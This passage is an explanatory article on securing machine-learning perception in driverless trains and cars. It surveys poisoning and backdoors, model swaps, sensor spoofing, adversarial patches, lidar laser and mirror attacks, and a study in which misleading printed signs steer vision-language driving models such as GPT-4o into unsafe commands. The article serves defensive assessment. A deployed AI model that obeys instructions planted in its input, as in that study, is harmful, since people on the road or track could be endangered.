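# Security assurance for machine learning in driverless trains and other safety-critical vehicles

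## How machine learning runs a train or car, and how it can be attacked

Driverless trains and automated cars use machine learning to find obstacles, tracks and signs in data from cameras and other sensors. Engineers build this software by collecting thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for recognising a person on the track. The result is a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training data. Security assurance means showing, with evidence, that the vehicle stays safe even when somebody deliberately tries to make the learned component, or anything around it, fail.

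In *safe.trAIn*, a Siemens presentation on the German research project of the same name, Zeller (2025) assumes that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles on open railway lines. He adds that no rail safety standard yet covers this kind of perception software.

### From the camera to the brake

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch rail operator NS ran a converted passenger train, without passengers, between Hengelo and Enschede. It completed 49 autonomous runs, totalling about 392 km, with a safety driver on board. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment in enough detail to trace how it would process a single obstacle, such as a person standing between the rails.

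A stereo camera (two cameras side by side) delivers ten images a second. A neural network, trained on 8,835 images, draws a box around anything it classifies as a person, a train, a buffer stop or a road vehicle. It has no category for a fallen tree, which would matter on a line through woodland. Tracking software compares the boxes from one image to the next, discards those that appear only for a moment and fills in those that are briefly missing. The offset between the two cameras' images gives a person's distance. A second learned model estimates where the rails run, up to the first switch, so the software can work out whether the person is on the track or beside it.

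From here on the software follows written rules. It treats the position of a person between the rails, or within half a metre of them, as a point the train must not pass. A person farther out, up to 1.5 m from the rails, only triggers a lower speed limit. If the obstacle is within 15 m of the train, the software requests the full service brake directly.

The switch from learned to written software matters for approval. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, argues that engineers can specify, verify and certify the reaction to a reported obstacle with conventional methods. Those methods do not establish whether the network detected the person.

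The camera's range also limits the train's speed. In static tests, the stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at up to 50 m. Braakman and colleagues calculate that the train needs 50 m to stop from 34 km/h and 247 m from 80 km/h, allowing one second for the computers and brakes to respond. The team reported no missed obstacles when the train was moving, which is encouraging, but those tests were run only at 20 km/h in good weather.

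The Dutch train relied only on its stereo camera while moving, because the team doubted the reliability of a second sensor box containing a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. Other designs combine several sensors. In safe.trAIn, lidars and a camera feed several detectors in parallel, one of which doesn't use machine learning. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a learned track detector that marks the rails in the camera image. Sensor fusion then merges the detectors' results before the software decides whether something blocks the way.

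Driverless vehicles combine different types of sensor because each type fails under different conditions. Lidar gives fine spatial detail and radar copes well with rain and snow, according to *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025), a page from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme. The programme's test train, AutomatedTrain, carries 26 sensors of five types. Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* reported from the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026 that the train can travel from a depot to a station without a driver at up to 40 km/h. Commercial service is still some way off. Standardisation and authorisation have to come first, according to Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania*.

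### Closed tracks and open ones

Metros have run without drivers for decades, and they can do so without machine learning. London's Docklands Light Railway dates from the 1980s, and Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, describes it as expressly designed for driverless operation. A metro operator can keep people off the track or detect them with fixed equipment. In Nuremberg, where two driverless lines have run since 2008, cameras and radar cover the platforms and sensors raise an alarm when somebody enters the tunnel, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

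People can still get onto a closed track. Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors* reports an average of one track intrusion per million passenger journeys, and 70% of the metros in its two benchmarking groups have few or no platform doors. But the operator knows where people are likely to get in and can put sensors there.

A regional line has no such boundary. The Czech test train that Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* has to cope with no barrier along the track, frequent unprotected level crossings, and freight and passenger trains on the same rails. The detector therefore has to be on the train and see well ahead. The standard for driverless metros, by contrast, only requires the system to detect a collision by the moment of contact, as *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake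 Performance Metric* (2023) points out.

Engineers classify train automation by grade of automation (GoA), from GoA0 to GoA4. The table follows the division of tasks in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026).

| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track | Staff on board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic speed protection | Driver | Driver |
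| GoA2 | System, under the driver's supervision | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant for doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | System | System | None needed |

On an open line, the step from GoA2 to GoA3 is the one that brings in the learned detector.

Cars have their own automation scale, from level 0 to level 5. At level 3 a human must take over when prompted, while a level 4 car needs no human within defined situations. A car's chain from sensor to brake is much like a train's, with steering added. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), notes that a car's learned software may control steering and brakes directly or pass its output to conventional software first.

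Whatever the vehicle, its developers have to state the route, weather, light and traffic conditions in which it is meant to work. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). The Dutch tests took place in summer, in daylight and mostly on dry days. An ODD based only on those tests would have to exclude night and fog, and probably any speed above 34 km/h where people might be on the track.

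The ODD then frames the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be that the train will stop for a person on the track. Narrower claims support it, and test results, analyses and records support those. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a graphical notation for this argument. Zeller notes that safety requirements take no account of whether a function uses machine learning, while developers of learned software produce scores and thresholds, and he questions what exactly those scores are evidence for.

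### A camera in fog and a camera deceived

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause, but in practice traditional safety analysis covers faults and errors, not attacks. Security means protection against people who deliberately try to make a system fail or behave incorrectly.

Suppose thick fog hides a person 40 m ahead, so the network fails to detect them and the train does not brake in time. This is a serious failure, but engineers can look up how often fog occurs on the line, measure how much it degrades detection, add a radar, or forbid driverless running until the fog clears.

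Suppose the air is clear and somebody has covered an object on the rails with a pattern designed to make the network mistake the object for background. The camera works, images arrive on time, and the conditions are well inside the ODD. If the trick works once, the attacker can repeat it. A miss rate of, say, one person in a hundred, measured in ordinary encounters, does not limit how often the network will miss under attack, because the attacker has chosen the kind of image that the network gets wrong.

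Attacks can undermine redundancy in the same way. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in ten thousand times. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* relies on this independence between channels. If an attacker designs one object to defeat both detectors, their errors are no longer independent and the one-in-ten-thousand figure no longer holds. Athar and colleagues point out that railway safety engineering assumes random, independent, statistically bounded failures, while an intelligent adversary can coordinate them. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) treats reliable detection in fog and protection of the sensors against manipulation as separate requirements.

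### Where an attacker can get in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, is the usual reference for the vocabulary of these attacks. It covers the life-cycle stage at which an attack takes place and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's catalogue entry (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The discussion below follows the life cycle of a train's detector, starting with the training data.

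Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. The attacker needs a way to insert pictures or change labels, but doesn't need access to a train. A labelling contractor or anyone with write access to a shared dataset could do it. BSI warns that the risk rises when developers use outside data or pre-trained models, and rail developers have good reason to use them because recordings are scarce. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) provides annotated camera, lidar and radar recordings from Hamburg for such use. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse overall, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model fails only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a yellow sticky note on a traffic sign in BSI's example. A train's detector with a backdoor could pass its tests and later ignore an obstacle that carries the trigger.

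**The model file and its updates.** A trained model is a file of numbers, delivered to the train much like other software. Anyone who can modify files during delivery, at the supplier or in the maintenance workshop, can replace the model without touching the training data. The replacement might overlook people, brake for shadows, or misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Every train that loads the update will have the same defect. An attacker who can only read the file can still steal a copy and use it to test deceptive patterns in private.

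An attacker can spoof a vehicle's sensors by feeding false signals to a camera, lidar, radar or satellite receiver. This requires a transmitter or light source within range, but no access to the software. Jamming a sensor will often just stop the train, if the software registers the fault. The Dutch train, for example, applied its full service brake when the perception unit failed or the position became invalid. A false signal that looks plausible is more dangerous. A phantom obstacle makes the train stop unnecessarily. A false satellite position can shift the train on its digital map, and Braakman and colleagues note that a positioning error could make it stop in the wrong place for an obstacle.

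In an evasion attack, the attacker alters or stages what the camera sees without touching the sensors or software. This takes physical access to the trackside, which is easy on an unfenced line, and usually some knowledge of the model. BSI's example is a small alteration that makes a classifier read a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit. On a train, the network might mistake a person for background, so the train would not brake. An attacker could also target the track detector. If it places the rails a metre too far to the left, the software may treat a correctly detected person as a bystander. The Dutch design limits this risk at short range by monitoring the whole front of the train, regardless of the estimated curve. BSI also describes projecting a traffic sign onto a wall. The camera and classifier both work as intended in this case, and only context reveals that the sign is false. How well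 these attacks work in practice has to be tested by experiment.

**The computers and networks around the model.** An intruder may be able to attack a train without attacking its machine learning. In August 2023 attackers halted trains in Poland by transmitting a radio-stop command that the receivers accepted without authentication. This required no sophisticated malware, as Athar and colleagues stress. A driverless train can also be attacked in other ways, such as through remote maintenance sessions, technicians' laptops or the link to a remote driver. In the Dutch trial a remote operator could stop the train and then drive it, so an intruder who controlled that link could control the train. An intruder on the onboard network might instead delete a person from the list of detected objects after the model had correctly identified them. Such attacks often cause only a safe stop, but many safe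 stops at once can paralyse a railway.

One way to tell conventional attacks from attacks on machine learning is to ask whether they would still work if a human driver replaced the learned component. The Polish attack would, since it worked on trains with drivers. Poisoning would not, because there would be no training data to corrupt, and a pattern tuned to fool a neural network would probably look to a driver like an odd piece of cloth. Swapping the model file falls in between, since the break-in is conventional but the damage is done through the learned component. Digital signatures, separated networks and controlled maintenance access make conventional intrusion harder and also protect the model file. They cannot authenticate the scene in front of the train, so a train could pass every conventional security test and still fail to detect a person whose coat carries an adversarial pattern.

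### Who decides

The safety regulator decides whether a vehicle may run or go on sale. In Germany this is mainly the Federal Railway Authority for trains and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for road vehicles, which share the work with European bodies. One route to approval compares the machine with the human it replaces. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) cite an EU regulation that allows a simplified approach where functions and interfaces are similar, and they supply 711 measurements of drivers' performance for the comparison. Comparison with a driver is sensible for testing how the machine copes with fog, but much less useful for patterns that only a neural network misreads.

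An independent assessor checks whether the developer's evidence supports the developer's claims and reports the findings. The regulator uses that report but makes the decision itself. In Germany, the assessor is often one of the TÜVs, the country's technical inspection companies. Several TÜVs prepared a conceptual assessment for safe.trAIn.

The national cybersecurity agency, in Germany the BSI, studies attacks and develops requirements and test methods, but it does not normally approve trains or cars. In the presentation *Towards Secure AI Systems*, von Twickel (2023), the head of a BSI division, judged that methods and tools for auditing learned systems either did not exist or were not yet practical enough, and named a technical guideline for vehicle approval as a goal. The agency can influence whether a vehicle runs only if a regulator or assessor adopts such methods.

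## Experiments that attacked vehicle perception

In 2018 researchers caused neural networks to miss road signs by sticking black and white blocks on them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, reports high success rates for this method, RP2. In *MobilBye* (2019), another team left real signs untouched and used a projector mounted on a drone to project a false speed-limit sign for a Renault Captur driving through a city. The car's Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. It did not report most of the implausible limits the team tried, including 3 and 200, but it showed 110 when they projected 180.

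In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues attacked vehicle perception with "phantoms", images of objects that are not there. When they inserted a road sign into a digital advertisement for a fraction of a second, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road (*bAdvertisement*, 2022). According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, an exposure of 0.42 seconds was enough to deceive the Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough for a Mobileye system. The Dutch test train's camera takes ten images a second, so the shorter phantom would appear in one or two images, and the tracking software would probably discard it. The longer one would appear in four or five, which might be enough to stop the train. *bAdvertisement* then showed that a printed advertisement with a hidden sign could also deceive the Mobileye camera, without the attacker being present.

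Each of these demonstrations involved only one or two products. The usual objection is that attacks succeed against a single network in a laboratory but fail against a whole vehicle. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of realistic adversarial patches, supports this objection. Existing patch attacks that had achieved close to 100% success on simpler benchmarks failed on most of REAP's images.

### Four cars on a parking deck

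*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of the objection so far. The team tested whether printed stickers could keep four cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling US brands. The sticker patterns came from three published attacks: RP2 and two newer ones, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The team had no access to the cars' software, so it used a black-box transfer attack. It tuned the patterns on two publicly available networks and hoped they would also work on the unknown network in each car.

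One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others recognised only one, which made five pairings of car and sign. Six sticker patterns for each pairing gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the signs in every run without stickers. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two, they hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

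The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE did worst, failing against all four cars tested, although its original paper reported a transfer rate of 89.8% and a success against an unnamed commercial car.

The low average is only partly reassuring, because it applies to an attacker who picks a car and a pattern at random. An attacker targeting the vulnerable model could rent one, try the six stop-sign patterns and find the two that work. But three runs are few, and a pattern that worked only 60% of the time would still succeed in all three about one time in five. The team counted an attack as successful when the dashboard failed to display the sign, so the experiment doesn't show what a car would have done at the junction.

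### Why a stored sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that something in the cars' design made signs hard to hide. To test this, they held a sign beside a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its location, and kept the sign in memory until they passed it. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

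Hiding a sign is much harder when the car stores the signs it detects. If one second of correct detection is enough for the car to store a sign, the sticker has to prevent detection during the whole approach. Storage also makes attacks with fake signs easier, because the car then only has to detect the fake for one second.

The effect is easy to calculate. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in those stretches. Then:

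Chance of hiding a real sign throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the hiding attack, which must succeed in every stretch, works 3.1% of the time, while the fake sign, which must succeed in only one, works 96.9% of the time. A conventional evaluation would average over the camera frames and report a 50% success rate for both attacks.

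Wang and colleagues then applied these formulas to the published attacks. They printed the patterns, measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 m and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. The last two columns of the table show the results for stop signs.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars | Average rate of hiding the sign, full knowledge | Estimated chance of hiding it throughout |
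| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Another version of SIB makes a fake stop sign appear. Its average success rate was about a third of the hiding version's, but it had an estimated 87.6% chance of getting a fake sign into the car's memory.

The formula for hiding may underestimate the attacker's chances. It multiplies the rates as if the stretches were independent, but a sticker that works or fails against a network in one stretch will tend to do the same in neighbouring stretches. This correlation hardly improves the chances of RP2, which hid the sign only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 m, but it could matter for SIB.

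Storage also can't explain all the failed attacks on the parking deck. No pattern worked on the one car that did not store signs, while two worked on a car that did store stop signs. The team calls storage only one potential major factor. It seems at least as likely that most patterns didn't transfer to the cars' networks.

### Lasers and mirrors against lidar

An attacker can corrupt a lidar's distance measurements with a laser. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on localisation, the software that works out a vehicle's position by matching lidar scans to a map. The attackers chose where to place the laser beside the road by calculating where the matching was most fragile. In experiments with real ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three popular localisation algorithms they tested.

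Conventional lidar spoofing often fails in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets and building interiors, because the software has plenty of genuine structure to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in such places by changing the false signal over time. The paper also describes a practical defence that uses the vehicle's inertial sensors. These measure acceleration and rotation, so software can estimate how far the vehicle has moved without observing its surroundings. Comparing this estimate with the lidar position detected the spoofing accurately and allowed much of the drift to be corrected. This comparison is more useful than adding a second lidar because an attacker with only a laser cannot alter the inertial measurements.

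Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used flat mirrors to redirect the beams, so that the sensor reported phantom obstacles or missed real ones. They tested this on a real sensor and then examined its effect on Autoware, an open-source driving system, where it disrupted object detection and triggered hazardous driving behaviour. They ran repeated trials in a simulator, where they could vary the set-up safely. The study went further than fooling an isolated detector, but Autoware is not production-car software.

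Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, point out that researchers have largely ignored how weather affects both the attacks and the defences. Results from clear days leave much uncertain for a railway that wants to run driverless trains through snow and fog.

### From a false detection to the brakes

A false detection has to pass through several more steps before it affects the vehicle's motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced whether and how the errors get from the sensor to the brakes. In one of their examples, an attacker uses a laser to create a phantom car in front of a real one.

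If the lidar detector reports the phantom, the vehicle's response depends on how the software combines the lidar and camera results. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it will not brake for a phantom that only the lidar detects. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the vehicle will brake for the phantom, but an attacker who wants to hide a real obstacle must defeat both sensors. A designer who uses this more cautious rule to protect people on the track will therefore have to accept more stops for phantoms.

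The tracker drops objects that appear only briefly, so an attack that works in a single frame usually achieves nothing. But once a phantom object has appeared often enough for the tracker to accept it, the tracker fills in the frames in which the attack failed. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as only moderately continuous, but note that tracking can make it continuous. Because the tracker fills gaps, it also makes it harder to hide a real object that it has already seen.

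Prediction, the last step before the driving decision, estimates where each object will go. To make a car brake hard, a stationary phantom would have to appear very close, and creating one within 5 m is difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving phantom at medium range more feasible. The tracker follows the phantom, the software predicts that its path will conflict with the car's, and the car brakes to avoid a collision. The analysis is qualitative. Two experts drew up a graph for each attack and then settled their differences, so it identifies plausible attack routes but doesn't measure how often they work.

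An attacker can also leave these later steps very little time. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes images that use perspective to create an illusion for an approaching car. In a driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in sunny and cloudy conditions once the car was within 7 to 8 m. In the evening and at night it succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, at 4 to 7 m. The attacker didn't need to know the car's model. At 50 mph a car covers 8 m in about a third of a second, too little time for the tracker to correct much or for the car to stop. However, the cameras, paint and lighting in the simulator are cleaner than on a road.

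Traffic lights are the closest thing on the road to railway signals. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), researchers attacked traffic light detection, both digitally and in the real world, by placing a printed patch under the light. As far as they knew, this was the first such attack to use a patch. They mention that real systems can smooth detections over time to avoid flickering, so a patch would have to overcome that smoothing too.

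Most published attacks that worked in the laboratory probably fail in a complete vehicle, and the tests on the parking deck are good evidence for that. But some do succeed, since one production car failed to detect a stop sign in every run with two of the patterns, and a Tesla braked for a sign in an advertisement. An attacker will look for exactly these cases, so a low average success rate is weak evidence that a particular vehicle is secure.

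### Written instructions in front of the camera

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The system gives the model camera images, prompts it to describe what is ahead and what the vehicle should do, and turns the answer into a driving command. Because the model can also read text in the images, attackers have a new way to influence its answer.

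In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with misleading instructions in the scene and optimised both the wording and the colours. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or break into its software, but can query the model beforehand and knows the developer's standing instructions to it. They attacked GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5. Their tests used DriveLM, a driving system based on a vision-language model, with street images from a public dataset, as well as simulated drone tasks. They collected just over a hundred images in all.

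On street images that the team had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the command the attacker wanted in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without an attack. For InternVL the figure was 51.3%, but it gave the wrong command in 33.1% of cases even with no sign in the picture, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points.

The team then used a small robot car with a second one blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers attached a printed sign to the blocking car or placed one beside it, and varied the lighting and positions.

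| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking car | Sign beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The percentages in the table are the share of photographs for which the model output the attacker's command, not the share of runs that ended in a collision. The test closest to a complete system used a simulated drone that had to choose a roof to land on. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

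In one answer, GPT-4o described the robot car ahead and mentioned a possible collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model had detected the obstacle correctly and failed in deciding what to do, so a better camera or a more accurate detector would not have helped. A fixed rule applied after the model probably would have. One example is the Dutch train's rule of braking for any obstacle within 15 m, which text on a sign cannot override.

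*Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text in images reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across the 99 vision-language models tested in the SCAM benchmark. But Burbano and colleagues used two general-purpose models that had no special training for driving and are no longer current. They did not test the attack on a commercial driving system. A train whose detector only draws boxes around people and vehicles is not exposed to the attack, because that kind of network does not follow written instructions. The problem would arise if a train used a vision-language model to judge unusual scenes on the line, which is the sort of task that makes these models attractive.

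### What changes on a railway

Few attacks on rail perception have been published. The most direct example is *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which simulated rain, snow and fog in images and added two attacks that didn't require access to the track-detection model's internals. Recall, the share of actual tracks that the model finds, fell by 90.18% on average with the stronger attack and by 61.90% with the other. These figures combine the effects of the weather and the attack, so they don't show how much the attack alone reduced recall. They also cover only the detection model, without a second sensor or tracker to catch its errors.

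Other rail studies look for failures without assuming an attacker. In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) at Siemens ran an automated search for combinations of rain, fog, blur and noise that made a network fail to detect the track, and found some that did so on particular groups of images. The search was meant for testing, but it does not need the network's gradients, the internal information that many attacks rely on, so an attacker who could only query the model could run a similar one. The attacker could then wait for weather that causes a failure instead of forging an input. VALU3S's *Computer vision system's operating limitations identification* similarly compares the detection of railway signals and speed signs under different conditions.

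Researchers may have published few attacks on rail perception partly because they have had few benchmarks to test them on. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes itself as the first benchmark suite for rail perception. It concentrates on track detection, object detection and vegetation because these differ most from the corresponding tasks on roads. Results from cars can still apply to trains, but the attacker's task changes in several ways.

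Trains need far more room to stop than cars because steel wheels have little friction on steel rails (Kageyama, 2024, *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*). An attacker therefore has to hide something for less time. The Dutch train needs 247 m to stop from 80 km/h. If it had a detector with a range of 300 m, the attacker would have to hide a person for only 53 m, which is about 2.4 seconds, or 24 images at ten images a second. If the detector found the person after that, the train could reduce the force of the impact but not avoid it. A car approaching a stop sign can still use a late detection, which is why hiding signs from cars proved so hard.

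The distance also makes attacks harder. At 247 m, a pattern fills about a twenty-fourth of the image area it fills at 50 m, so a printed patch of the usual size might shrink to a few pixels. Illusions that work only within 8 m would take effect far too late to hide an obstacle, but they could still stop a train, because a phantom at 8 m is well inside the Dutch train's 15 m limit.

Small objects are hard to detect even without an attack. The developers of *RailGen* (2026) had only 398 real images of small foreign objects on tracks for training and 102 for evaluation, so they generated artificial ones. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2023) adds that generic detectors don't have enough object categories for everything that can end up on a line. An attacker might therefore need only an ordinary object of a kind that the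 network never learned, rather than a specially designed pattern, and the attack would look like an accident afterwards.

A train's camera passes each point on the line at the same height and the same distance from the trackside, several times a day, whereas an attacker on a road can't know exactly where a car will be when its camera takes the decisive image. A side experiment by Burbano and colleagues, with the drone that had to choose a roof, suggests how much this could help an attacker. Signs designed for a single view deceived GPT-4o in 84.35% of cases, against 72.75% for signs designed to work across several views. On new views, the specialised signs dropped to 48.44%, while the general ones stayed at about 71%. On a railway the view hardly changes from one train to the next, so a specialised attack might keep most of its advantage. The attacker could also leave a pattern by the track,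 watch how passing trains react and improve it.

The operator can also use the fixed route. It knows where every signal and speed sign stands, so the software can reject a sign that is not on the map. A position error of 4.2 m puts a car in the wrong lane, but a train's software can discard any position beside the rails unless it falls on a neighbouring track. Recordings from earlier trains show what the line normally looks like. Brucker and colleagues built on this idea by training a network on ordinary railway images to generate a version of the scene without obstacles. Such a system can detect an out-of-place object without identifying it. It outperformed the other learning-based methods in their comparison, but the obstacles were artificially added to the images and were not designed to escape detection.

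## safe.trAIn: a safety case for a driverless regional train

Before a driverless train can run on an open line, its developer has to argue that the learned detector will find a person on the track. Nobody seems to have made that argument successfully yet, and the safe.trAIn project tried to work out what it would look like. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with a budget of about €23 million. Siemens AG coordinated the project, and its rail company, Siemens Mobility, led the technical work. The other partners included two Fraunhofer institutes, two universities, several small AI and software firms, three TÜVs and the standards bodies DIN and VDE.

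Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens Mobility, that the partners wanted a prototype mature enough to show how a safety case could be made in principle. The partners did not aim to build a finished train or complete a safety case.

### What the system has to detect

The project dealt with two kinds of obstacle, people on the track, whom the train endangers, and large objects such as cars, which endanger the train and its passengers. Drivers currently look out for both. Under Deutsche Bahn's rulebook, they must watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wire for irregularities, and judge for themselves what counts as one. The engineers had to replace that judgement with numbers, such as the distance at which the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. They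 also divided the space ahead of the train into three zones. In the outermost zone, the system only tracks objects. It prepares to react when something enters the middle zone, and reacts immediately to anything in the danger zone, which covers the space the train will pass through and the area right beside it.

The team started with detecting people in ideal conditions, because the car industry already had data and methods for detecting pedestrians. It turned to large objects in the second half of the project, and first had to define what counted as large.

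Most of the detectors use machine learning. A camera-based model detects the rails. Several models detect people, including a large network that assigns every pixel to a category and a much smaller three-layer network whose decisions are easier to explain. The detector for large obstacles builds on foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data.

The software then merges the results in three stages. It first combines measurements of the same type, such as the point clouds of two lidars, then matches lidar points to the boxes in the camera image, and finally combines all detections into one model of the surroundings. A Kalman filter updates this model by predicting where each object should be next and correcting the estimate with the new measurement, so the estimate becomes more certain the longer the sensors detect an object. Some fusion rules require several sensors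 to detect an object, and some require only one. Meller and colleagues describe this mixture as a balance between missing obstacles and stopping unnecessarily. Two monitors then check the output, including whether objects continue plausibly from one moment to the next.

The safety argument relies heavily on "dissimilar" paths, meaning chains of sensors and software that work differently and should therefore fail in different situations. One path might use a camera and a neural network, another a lidar and conventional software. Meller and colleagues describe these paths as a feature of the architecture. In TÜV Rheinland's report on its part of the work, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) writes that the project considered the idea but did not implement it. He also found it unclear whether the combined components performed better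 than the individual ones. The two accounts may be compatible, since a design can provide for redundancy that the prototype lacks, but only a working prototype can show whether the redundancy helps.

### A target of one miss in a hundred

According to the project's analyses, a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. Because the safety function is needed so rarely, the project chose to measure its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. Safety experts drew event trees, which are diagrams of the ways an incident can unfold, and multiplied the probabilities along each branch. From these they derived a maximum PFD of 1%.

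The project calculated the PFD from recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

Recall = obstacles detected ÷ (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

PFD = 1 − recall

A detector that finds 990 out of 1,000 people on the track has a recall of 99% and a PFD of 1%, so it just meets the target. Meller and colleagues equate this target with safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four levels of required reliability for safety functions. In IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, SIL 2 covers PFDs from 0.1% up to 1% for rarely needed functions, so the project's target is at the lenient end of that range. The target also matches the 1% error probability that a 1993 study by Hinzen in Aachen assigned to train drivers.

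Meller and colleagues add that ATO-Risk, an earlier project on acceptable risk for automated trains, confirmed SIL 2. Röhrig, however, writes that the ATO-Risk analysis of obstacle detection did not fully apply to safe.trAIn, partly because it counts periodic equipment tests as reducing risk. Such tests make sense for parts that wear out, but he expects the failures of a learned detector to be mainly systematic, meaning built in from the start.

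A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, unlike a worn relay, which may fail intermittently. The 1% therefore measures how often ordinary encounters happen to produce images that the network gets wrong. It does not measure how often an attacker could produce them.

The formula also doesn't define what counts as one demand. Developers usually count recall per object and image, but a train approaching a person records many images. A detector that misses the person in one image out of five may still find them in time if the misses are scattered, while one that misses only one image in a hundred could cause a collision if all its misses fall on the same person. Safety depends on the PFD per encounter, and an estimate based on single-image recall can be too high or too low.

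Even if the detector made no mistakes, a test would need 299 independent encounters to demonstrate 99% recall with 95% confidence. A fleet of 50 trains, each meeting at most one dangerous obstacle a year, would need at least about six years to collect that many in service.

### Testing without a railway line

Test runs on lines in normal use are expensive and hard to arrange, so the project built a virtual test field. Its software loads recorded or synthetic sensor data, runs the detection system on it, calculates the metrics and passes the results to a tool that assembles the safety case. Each test scenario begins as a description in words, for instance a person standing on the track in the rain. Engineers turn this into ranges of values, such as distances and amounts of rain, and then choose specific values to test.

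The real data came from the grounds of a railway company in Berlin-Spandau, where Siemens Mobility drove a vehicle with sensors towards dummies of people and cars. Another partner, BIT Technology Solutions, generated the synthetic data.

The test field is part of a process that the project calls safeMLOps. Whenever somebody changes a model or its data, the software repeats the relevant tests and updates the safety case, because a safety case for one version of a network may not hold for the next.

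### From 22 concerns to evidence

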